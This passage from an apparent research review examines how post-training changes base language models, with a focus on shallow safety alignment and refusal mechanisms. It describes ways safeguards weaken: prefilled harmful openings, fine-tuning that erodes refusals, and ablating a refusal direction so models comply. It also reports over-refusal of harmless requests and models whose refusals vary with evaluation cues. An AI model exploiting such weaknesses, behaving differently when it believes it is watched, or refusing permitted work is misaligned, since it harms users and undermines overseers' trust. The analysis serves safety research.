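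There is some evidence that the prompt is responsible for the gap. Zhao and colleagues searched 100 high-quality conversations for the ones that helped most. Adding three of them to URIAL raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, which closes about two thirds of the gap. But they had selected the conversations for their effect on MT-Bench, and the win rate on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, rose by only about one point. Adding randomly chosen conversations stopped helping after 10 to 30.

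The poor second-turn scores are easier to explain, because URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. When the researchers extended its three examples to two turns each, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA had the same weakness and a similar fix. GPT-4's base model was almost certainly able to answer a follow-up question, so its second-turn score of 5.04 probably reflects a failure of the prompt. When prompting succeeds, it shows that the model can do something, given what the prompt contains, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

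Some of URIAL's success came from how it selected tokens rather than from its prompt. Lin and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, after lowering the probability of tokens it had already used. With similar settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's answers got much worse with more random sampling, while the chat model's scores hardly changed. Some base models therefore already rank good answers highly, and post-training seems to make such answers reliable under almost any sampling method.

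Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples. On Mistral 7B v0.2, URIAL's answers without their questions worked about as well as complete pairs (6.94 against 6.99), so the model didn't need to see how answers relate to questions. But pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04, well below the 6.52 the model got with no examples. With six examples, the same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 2.13, on a scale that starts at 1. The models were clearly learning something from the prompt, in this case that answers need not fit their questions.

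Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL's written rules made almost no difference to MT-Bench scores. They did not test safety, so this result does not conflict with the strong safety score of Llama 2 70B with one harmless example. The rules may affect refusals a good deal while having very little effect on ordinary answers.

### Three rules in place of a prompt

A prompt of 671 words can hold a lot of information. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, used far less. They wrote three rules by hand that adjust the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B:

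p(w) ∝ p_base(w) × e^s(w)

Here s(w) is the total score that the rules assign to token w. The first rule raises the score of the token that ends a response by 15/250 for each token written so far. After 100 tokens this score is 6, which multiplies the probability of stopping, relative to that of a token with a score of zero, by about 400. The second rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already used in the response. The third changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It slightly favours exclamation marks and the symbols for lists and headings, and it penalises some formatting marks and the words "I", "We", "What" and "should".

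The opponent was the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples, and an equally good model would have won half the comparisons. Llama 2 7B won 2.4 per cent by itself and 24.4 per cent with the rules. Removing any one of the three rules lowered its win rate to between 10 and 16 per cent. Even with all three, the model is a mediocre assistant, and Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of the three responses they print is a good answer. But the rules contain no facts, examples or description of an assistant, so nearly everything in those responses came from pre-training.

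This is also better evidence about the size of the change to instruction following than a count of changed tokens is. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, yet working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. Three short rules show that part of the change to instruction following is simple as well as sparse.

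The rules penalise "I", "We" and "should", and the score of −5 for "I" divides its odds by about 150. Hewitt and colleagues added these penalties because base models used the words to refuse ordinary requests by mistake. The Llama 2 base model therefore already used the wording of refusal, often enough to cause problems, but did not reliably limit it to requests that should be refused. The penalties would presumably also suppress some proper refusals, but the researchers measured only instruction following.

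In a companion experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers with all the questions deleted. It won 43.3 per cent of comparisons with a version trained on both questions and answers. The base model could already match answers to questions. Given a question, it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to some other question 80.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model (77.4 per cent). An early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately put any instruction data into pre-training, gave similar results. Training on poems alone also taught Llama 2 7B to answer general questions to some extent, with a win rate of 22.9 per cent, but training on chess games did not.

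### Reproducing a chat model's answers

Ratings and win rates show that two answers are about equally good, which is different from showing that they have the same content. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked at content directly, using 7B base models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and their chat versions. They reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems and measured overlap as

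J(A, B) = stems in both answers / stems in either answer

A chat model's answers to the same question vary somewhat, so the average overlap between two of them is a natural target for a prompted base model. For Llama 2 Chat, this overlap was 0.34 on a set of open-ended questions and 0.36 on a set of controversial ones. With the best prompts, the base model's answers overlapped with the chat model's by 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones.

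Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training captures the useful part of what a base model can produce and doesn't extend it, but the results from their best prompts only partly support this. For each question, they had GPT-4 summarise the chat model's answer, then prompted the base model with that summary and with examples whose answers resembled the chat model's. The base model was given notes on the text it was supposed to reproduce, so part of the overlap came from the prompt. The comparison also favours the base model because its score is for the closest of five attempts, while the target is an average over pairs.

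The ordinary URIAL prompt, with no such hints, left a clear difference between the base and chat models. On the controversial questions, rated with Lin and colleagues' method, the base Llama 2 7B with URIAL scored 4.00 for helpfulness and 3.18 for depth, while Llama 2 Chat scored 4.78 and 4.48. Lin and colleagues had found the two about equal, so that result depends on the choice of questions.

Another result from the same work fits the claim about origin better. The base Llama 2 usually answered a controversial question with a plain yes or no, and its answers varied between attempts. The chat model more often presented both sides in one longer response. Anything in the base model's answers that the chat model left out was generally of little use. So for open-ended questions, post-training seems mostly to collect points that the base model would have made across several attempts. Lake and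 colleagues did not study coding and other tasks with narrow solutions, where the evidence for new abilities is stronger.

### Newer base models

Developers now often include data in pre-training that they once kept for post-training, which makes recent base models harder to use for this purpose. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, the base models were trained in a late stage on 100 billion tokens that included instruction-following data. If such a model follows instructions when prompted, it learned to do so before post-training, but it may not have learned from ordinary text. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares sample responses and describes the Qwen3 base models as more "alignment-ready" than those of Llama 3. Qwen3 answered in orderly lists, while Llama 3 tended to loop or echo the prompt. The difference might reflect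 better pre-training in general or more assistant-like data.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a small pilot that tested refusal in Olmo 3 7B. The pilot gave the base model and its chat version the same 20 items in three settings. One presented the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, one presented it as real deployment, and one was neutral. The base model refused about 11 percentage points more often in the deployment setting than in either of the others.

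Post-training raised refusals by 34 points in the evaluation setting, 19 in deployment and 22 in neutral. This reversed the base model's order, so the chat model was more cautious when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. If post-training had only made the base model's existing assistant appear more reliably, we would expect the same cues to make both models cautious. Instead, it seems to have attached refusal to a different cue. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 20 items and a single pair of models.

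### Selecting a character or teaching a behaviour

A prompt could produce refusals in a base model in two ways. Pre-training text contains many kinds of speaker, among them assistants that decline things, and a prompt might make the model continue as one of those. Alternatively, the model might learn from the prompt itself that certain requests call for a refusal. If c stands for the kind of speaker that the model is imitating, then

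P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(refusal | c, prompt)

where the sum runs over all kinds of speaker. Selection changes the first factor, and teaching changes the second. Suppose an assistant character refuses nine harmful requests in ten and all other speakers refuse one in twenty. If the model gives the assistant a weight of 10 per cent, it refuses 13.5 per cent of the time. At full weight it refuses 90 per cent of the time, although no character's behaviour has changed.

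URIAL can't separate the two, because it describes an assistant, states a rule and demonstrates a refusal all at once. A researcher's informal check on Pythia 12B, posted as a comment in an online discussion of refusals by base models, comes closer. Pythia is useful here because its training text, the Pile, dates from 2020 and so contains no ChatGPT transcripts.

When the prompt only labelled the two speakers as user and assistant, Pythia refused 13 per cent of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. It refused 100 per cent of them after the researcher added the standard opening of Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. The opening describes a conversation between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers.

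The description doesn't mention harm, rules or refusal, and it includes no examples. If anything, asking for helpful answers should encourage the model to comply. The prompt can't have taught Pythia to refuse, so the refusals must have come from what the model had learned about such assistants from text. This is a clearer case of selection than anything in the URIAL results, although the evidence comes from a comment rather than a published experiment.

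But in many of the refusals, Pythia replied that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help, not that the request was wrong. A participant in the same discussion suggested that such apologies are very common online. Perhaps Pythia had learned to imitate a limited automated helper, which would be just as likely to refuse to write a poem. The comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so the 100 per cent figure doesn't show that Pythia was responding to harm.

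This also helps explain the low safety scores of Llama 2 7B with plain or retrieved examples. Those prompts showed an assistant that answers whatever the user asks, and the model did the same. An assistant character has no fixed tendency to refuse, and the prompt can make it refuse more or less often. For URIAL itself, selection and teaching probably both play a part. Testing the gardening rule alongside the safety rule could show how much each contributes. If a base model obeyed both rules equally well, the prompt would account for most of the refusals. If it obeyed the safety rule much more readily, or kept refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones after the rule was deleted, pre-training would have supplied more than the ability to follow instructions.

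## Where in a response aligned and base models differ

Ratings of whole answers measure how well a prompted base model can imitate an assistant, but they don't identify which words post-training changed. To find those words, researchers give a chat model and its base model the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. Lin and colleagues used answers that the chat models had written. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used harmful answers, which a chat model would normally never write. In both experiments, the two models' predictions became more alike as the answer went on, but how this bears on the claim about position depends on who wrote the text.

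### The chat model's own answers

Lin and colleagues gave chat models 1,000 requests and had them always pick the most probable next token. For each token of each answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had picked. They call a position unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

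On average, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 per cent were marginal and 7.8 per cent were shifted. The shifted share is slightly higher than the 5 to 7 per cent reported for three pairs of 7B models (Llama 2 with its official chat version, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with its official chat version).

Most of the shifted tokens reflected an assistant's manner. "Thank", "Hello" and "Here" open a reply or introduce a list, while "However", "cannot" and "sorry" introduce a caution or a refusal. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted, including most of those giving the breed's name, weight and length in an answer about the Chihuahua. The base model could also write a fluent answer of its own after the words "Thank you for asking! The".

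The gap also narrowed as the answer went on. The base model's probability for the chosen token kept rising and was close to 1 by the end. The chosen token's average rank was better than fifth soon after the fifth token.

These shares can overstate how similar the two models are. At 6 per cent, a 300-token answer contains 18 tokens that the base model would probably not have written, and any of them can change the text that follows. If the base model agreed with the chat model's choice 77.7 per cent of the time, independently at each position, it would reproduce a run of 20 tokens with probability 0.777^20, or about 0.6 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because agreement isn't really independent. Any two competent language models would also agree on many tokens, because so much of English is predictable. Comparing two separately trained base models would show how much of the 77.7 per cent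 comes from this predictability.

The chat model's text also partly explains the narrowing. By the fiftieth token, the base model's context includes fifty tokens of polite, well-organised assistant prose, and it continues in the same style. Those tokens steer the base model much as URIAL's example answers do, so its agreement with the chat model late in the answer doesn't mean that it would have produced the same text without them.

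Even taken at face value, the results only partly support the claim about position. Shifts are more common early in a response, but some frequently shifted words come later. "However" often appears in the middle of an answer, and "Remember" introduces the advice at the end.

### KL divergence at each position

Ranks ignore how confident a model is. KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account:

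KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p is the chat model's next-token distribution, q is the base model's, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In an invented example, a model has only two possible tokens at each position. At the start of a reply to a harmful request, these might be "Sorry" and "Sure". Later, inside a harmful answer, they might be "the" and "a".

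| Position | Chat model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token ("Sorry" / "Sure") | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 2.84 nats |
| Later token ("the" / "a") | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.002 nats |

The first value is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.95) = 2.916 − 0.077 = 2.839. At the later position, the same formula gives 0.0202 − 0.0179 = 0.0023. The first position contributes over a thousand times as much, although both models have the same vocabulary.

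KL divergence can also show changes that ranks miss. If the chat model gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.55, both rank it first and the position counts as unshifted, but the KL divergence is 0.54 nats. This difference matters when a model samples at random, and Zhao and colleagues found base models much less reliable than chat models in that setting.

### Harmful answers as the test text

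Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse, and obtained a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. They measured the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token position in those answers. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

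This tests something that Lin and colleagues' design can't, as a comparison of two hypothetical chat models shows. Model A has learned to open with a refusal when a request is harmful, and is otherwise identical to its base model. Model B has learned the same opening, but would also break off a harmful answer at any later point. When each writes its own reply to a harmful request, both refuse immediately and keep refusing, much as the base model would after the same opening, so the two models look the same. When they are given the text of a harmful answer instead, model A returns to its base model's predictions after a few tokens, while model B keeps giving a high probability to words that would end the answer.

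The chat models that Qi and colleagues tested behaved much more like model A. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment. As a result, once such a model has begun a harmful answer, little stops it from finishing.

Neither design can replace the other. We learn little from harmful answers about how post-training changes ordinary responses, such as recipes or letters of complaint, which make up most of what an assistant writes. The harmful answers also contain wording that neither the chat model nor the base model would have produced, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them.

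The two designs also relate differently to the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. The divergence between two models' whole responses is a sum over positions:

KL(whole responses) = Σₜ average of KL at position t

The KL divergence between a chat model and its base model has to be averaged over responses that the chat model itself produces. Qi and colleagues say that most of the KL "budget" for safety, meaning the limited amount by which the chat model can diverge from its base model, goes on the first few tokens. But they measured divergence along harmful answers, which a chat model hardly ever writes, so differences there add almost nothing to the average. The two models could differ enormously at the fiftieth token of a harmful answer and the average would barely change. A limited budget therefore can't explain why the divergence at that point is low. Training probably just left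 that part of the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Changing only the opening

If refusal depends mainly on how a response starts, a base model should become much safer when someone else writes the start. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first words of the response and letting the base model continue. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base (%) |
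|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When given the longest of these openings, base Gemma produced harmful answers less often than Gemma's chat version, which did so 2.1 per cent of the time without a supplied opening. Chat models of that generation nearly always used such openings on their own. Llama 2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 per cent of the harmful instructions, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" on 96.7 per cent.

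This supports the claim about origin, because a base model has had no training in refusing. It learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't help usually don't go on to help, so after "I apologize, but I cannot" it usually doesn't provide the thing requested. The effect of the wording fits this account. "I apologize" alone, which could also begin an apology for a late reply, left about one answer in seven harmful, and adding "but I cannot" eliminated most of those harmful answers.

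The test shows only that the ability to continue a refusal was present before alignment. The researchers decided which requests to refuse and supplied the opening words. The base model would presumably also refuse a harmless request, such as one for a pancake recipe, after "I apologize, but I cannot". To learn whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, one would have to measure how often it starts a refusal on its own, or examine its internals. An answer that doesn't receive the top harm score may also be incoherent rather than a refusal.

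In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) raised the scores of individual tokens instead of supplying an opening. To choose the tokens, they compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version gave every token in the vocabulary at each step of the chat version's answers to harmful questions, then averaged the differences. The tokens whose probability rose most in the chat version included "I", "cannot", "but", "Such" and "assistant", similar to the 2023 list. They then added 5 to the scores of the top 50 tokens at every step, which multiplies a token's odds against an unboosted one by about 150. Harmful answers on another benchmark fell from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. When they boosted 50 random tokens instead, the rate was 35 per cent.

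In the reverse experiment, banning all 50 tokens had a smaller effect, raising harmful answers only to 41.5 per cent. Most responses stayed harmless with "I" and "cannot" unavailable, so the model must have had other ways of not complying, although Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens. It's also unclear which model they altered, because they call it Qwen2.5-7B, their label for the base model, but draw their conclusion about the chat version. And since the boost applied at every step, it could also make the model refuse ordinary requests or produce incoherent text, even if the rate of harm is low.

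A third kind of intervention keeps the opening of a response nearly fixed while fine-tuning changes the rest. Further fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. They repeated the training with a penalty that held the first five tokens of each response close to the original model's predictions and constrained later tokens only weakly. The harmful rate was then 3.2 per cent, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 against 51.7). Preserving the opening was therefore enough to preserve most of Llama's refusals. Gemma's refusals hardly changed under either kind of training, so its results add little evidence.

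### Why safety training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace shallow alignment to the responses used in training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers to harmful requests, and nobody naturally writes half a set of dangerous instructions and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training never penalizes it for how it would have continued a harmful opening.

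Training can make a harmful answer much less likely by changing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so cutting the first from 0.95 to 0.001 makes the answer 950 times less likely, even if the rest stay as pre-training left them. An objective that depends only on the probability of the whole response gives the same score to a model that reached the same total probability by becoming less likely to write every part of the answer.

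Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation that would apply even to a training set of long, careful refusals. When a model trains on a token to which it already gives probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so the push is 95 times larger at a probability of 0.05 than at 0.99. A base model usually gives the start of a refusal a low probability, but it predicts the rest fairly well once that start is in the context. The opening tokens therefore supply most of the learning signal. The researchers prove a version of this, assuming that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token.

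To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token. For both kinds of answer, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and stayed high. The researchers consider a probability of around 0.5 already high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, and they present their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. At 0.5, the push is still about half as strong as it was at the opening, so the effect could make later changes smaller but is not enough to explain why they are nearly absent.

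The same point applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training that does include harmful answers. DPO raises the probability of a good response relative to a bad one, each measured against the starting model. Later tokens that the model already predicts confidently provide little signal, and lowering the probability of the bad response's first token quickly improves the score.

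In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose that the training signal decays with position for more general reasons. They argue that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency behind them and influence every later prediction. It isn't obvious why this would cause a steep decline. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers and uses the same weights at every position, so the loss at the hundredth token reaches those weights as directly as the loss at the first. If the architecture caused the decay, we would expect fine-tuning to struggle with late tokens on any data.

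Huang and colleagues' alignment score offers another reason, since a change late in a response matters little if the outcome is already settled. These explanations are compatible, and all of them except general decay depend on the model's training text, so different training data should produce deeper alignment.

### Training on interrupted answers

Qi and colleagues tested that prediction with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then, with no transition, a refusal. In half the cases k was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal. In the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss applied only to the refusal:

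loss = −log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

They built the examples from 256 harmful requests and fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on them for ten epochs. The rest of the training data paired harmless requests with the model's original replies, which preserved its ordinary behaviour.

On harmful answers, the retrained model's KL divergence from the base model stayed much higher over the later tokens. Given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model went on to produce harmful output in 57.0 per cent of cases and the retrained model in 4.5 per cent. On a general test of helpfulness, the win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent after retraining.

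So alignment need not be shallow, at least for Llama 2. The experiment also shows that claims about size and position are separate. A couple of hundred requests, very few by the standards of post-training, produced a change that reached far into the response. This is a counterexample for anyone who takes shallow alignment as evidence that safety training makes only a small change, or small datasets as evidence that its effects stop at the opening.

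The result is harder to reconcile with the claim about origin. In ordinary text, people rarely stop mid-sentence while giving instructions and say they can't help, and Qi and colleagues describe the examples as incoherent. The words of the refusal still come from what the model already knew, but fine-tuning seems to have had to teach it to break off.

### Later chat models

Developers may have changed their methods since Llama 2 came out in 2023, but Bach and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer family. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5. If the unit is the nat, 0.5 is still roughly the gap between giving a token a probability of 0.99 and giving it 0.55. So "shallow" describes where the difference is greatest, and the chat model still differs from its base model after the first few words.

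Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 of these at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on. In harmless contexts the counts were 30 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. They interpret the later ones as places where safety training was incomplete.

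The number of base-favoured tokens is a poor measure of unfinished training, because even a perfectly trained model would have some. Probabilities sum to one, so a chat model that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and those others are base-favoured by definition. The count is also highest at the opening of a response, where training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues explain those early tokens differently, as a contest between old and new preferences. Their counts compare the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of base model.

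In a more informative experiment, they lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the two models while the chat model was writing. This in effect exaggerates whatever the chat model had already learned to avoid. When a harmful answer had already been started, the unaltered chat model continued it in 47.5 per cent of cases and the altered one in 0.2 per cent. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by a point or two. If the late differences between the models had been noise, exaggerating them should not have made the model safer. Safety training therefore seems to have affected later positions in the right direction, but too weakly to change the outcome.

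### Moving the decision

Other researchers accept that a few tokens decide the response and try to choose which tokens those are. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a line stating its decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. They train it by reinforcement learning on long conversations. In the simpler of two versions, the reward depends only on whether the decision is right for that conversation, not on the reply.

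Given the same instructions, the trained model diverged from the original model throughout the assessment. The divergence peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The original model was already a chat model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Qwen3-8B), so the comparison shows only what the extra training added and can't be compared with the curves for pre-trained models.

Ma and colleagues tried to use shallow alignment rather than repair it, and their design resembles the refusal-opening test. The model writes an assessment of the request, then a decision, then its reply. When they forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training. Training only the tokens up to the decision made the replies safer. When they removed the decision line but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test. A short stretch of text still determines what follows, but it now comes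 after the assessment.

With the simpler reward, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent for Llama and from 46.1 to 93.4 per cent for Qwen. But the refusal rate on XSB, a benchmark for mistaken refusals of acceptable requests, also rose, from 30.0 to 54.4 per cent for Llama and from 15.6 to 56.8 per cent for Qwen. A model can become safer at every position by becoming more likely to refuse any request, and a divergence curve measured only on harmful requests would not show this increase in refusals.

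*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, compares safety prompts with general requests. Its trained model diverged strongly from the starting model throughout its responses to safety prompts, including the final answer, but very little on general data. This is the clearest case of a change that does not fade along the response. However, the divergence doesn't show that the model became safer, because a model that adopted a new way of discussing policy whenever a request looked risky would produce the same pattern even if its decisions had not improved.

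### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes a chain of thought, the first token of its answer may be the thousandth token it generates. Its decision about a harmful request could come before the reasoning, during it, or at the start of the answer. If the reasoning affects that decision, the claim about position should fail for these models.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether reasoning affects refusal in four open models. They collected 1,946 prompts, including many borderline ones, and had each model write five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. A grader scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If only the prompt mattered, the scores for a prompt would vary as much within one chain as across all its chains. But if one of two chains always led to 0 and the other always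 led to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers and zero within each chain.

Fixing the chain reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the chain almost entirely determined the outcome before the answer's first token.

They then restarted the model after each sentence of its reasoning to find where the outcome was determined, using 32 prompts for which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On a prompt about identity theft, an opening that described someone else asking the question led to refusal in all 15 runs, while one that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to almost complete compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen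 model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the shift towards an outcome was more gradual. Its developers had trained it to reason explicitly about safety policies, whereas the distilled models have no documented safety training of that kind.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that refusal could be predicted even earlier. They trained a simple classifier on the final-layer vector at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A similar classifier that used only the text of that token did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at its end, before the model had written anything.

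They also cut off the reasoning at different points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured how open the outcome still was with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. The measure is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all the answers agree. After a fifth of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2, a value that corresponds to about 95 per cent of answers agreeing. The text of the reasoning could be misleading about how open the outcome was. Between 15 and 34 per cent of the chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but roughly three quarters of those switches came when the outcome was already nearly fixed.

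The two groups asked different questions, which is why these results seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning affects refusal. Ri and colleagues compared different prompts, and the outcome for many of them is predictable from the start because they are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared different chains of reasoning for the same prompt, then concentrated on the cases where the outcome varied. Such cases can exist even when a classifier is right nine times in ten. The studies mostly agree where they overlap, since both found that the outcome is usually settled early in the reasoning, though GPT-OSS-20B was a partial exception in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study.

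Reasoning changed some decisions, though not always for the better. When Ri and colleagues compared each model with its reasoning turned on and off, 70 to 97 per cent of prompts had the same majority outcome. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Safety training aimed at the reasoning also tended to improve one and worsen the other. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9 to 30.9 per cent, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent.

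The start of the answer can still matter in some of these models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to estimate, token by token, how strongly a model's activations pointed towards refusal. In reasoning models that did poorly on safety tests, the estimate dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. A model can evidently carry a refusal signal through its whole chain of thought and lose it just before answering. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, which did better on the tests, showed little or no drop.

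In these models, "the first few tokens of a response" can mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. The early reasoning now plays much of the role that the opening apology played in Llama 2, and the boundary before the answer still plays some of it. All the open models in these experiments have about 20 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may use their reasoning better. Ri and colleagues leave open which stage of training produces the signal at the first token. If pre-training produces it, a token-by-token comparison of outputs could miss it, because a base model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

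## The refusal direction in chat models

If a classifier can predict refusal from a model's activations, the activations contain information about the coming response, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Six of the models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, and the other seven through preference training.

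### Removing and adding a direction

For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at the same layer and token position. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get the difference of means, d.

Suppose that activations contain only two numbers, and that the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average (1, 1). The difference d is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 0) has a component of 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 along it. Ablation subtracts exactly that much of the direction:

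x′ = x − (x · r) r = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The result's component along the refusal direction is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. Both numbers changed because the direction combines them in fixed proportions. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, so no layer could restore the component for a later layer to use.

To steer the model, they added the whole difference d to its activations at a single layer. This turns the typical harmless activation, (1, 1), into the typical harmful one, (4, 5).

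Ablation tests whether refusal depends on the component. If it does, the model should stop refusing after ablation. Steering tests whether the component is enough to cause refusal. If it is, steering should make the model refuse requests that it would normally answer.

Both predictions held. On 100 new harmful requests, the unaltered models refused nearly every time, and refusal largely disappeared after ablation. In Llama 3 8B, the share of responses that contained a stock refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 per cent. The share that a separate safety classifier judged safe fell less, from 97 to 15 per cent, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

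Steering had the opposite effect, causing refusals in a test on 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, calling it "dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, describing the task as illegal and unethical.

### What ablation leaves intact

Ablation would be weak evidence about refusal if it simply damaged the model. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran standard benchmarks before and after it. Five of the 13 models show the range of results:

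| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |

Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed in most models, though Qwen 7B lost six points in mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

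Many TruthfulQA questions invite agreement with a conspiracy theory or a stereotype, so a good answer often has to disagree. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unaltered Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. After ablation, its answer acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, then suggested reasons why a government might hide the truth.

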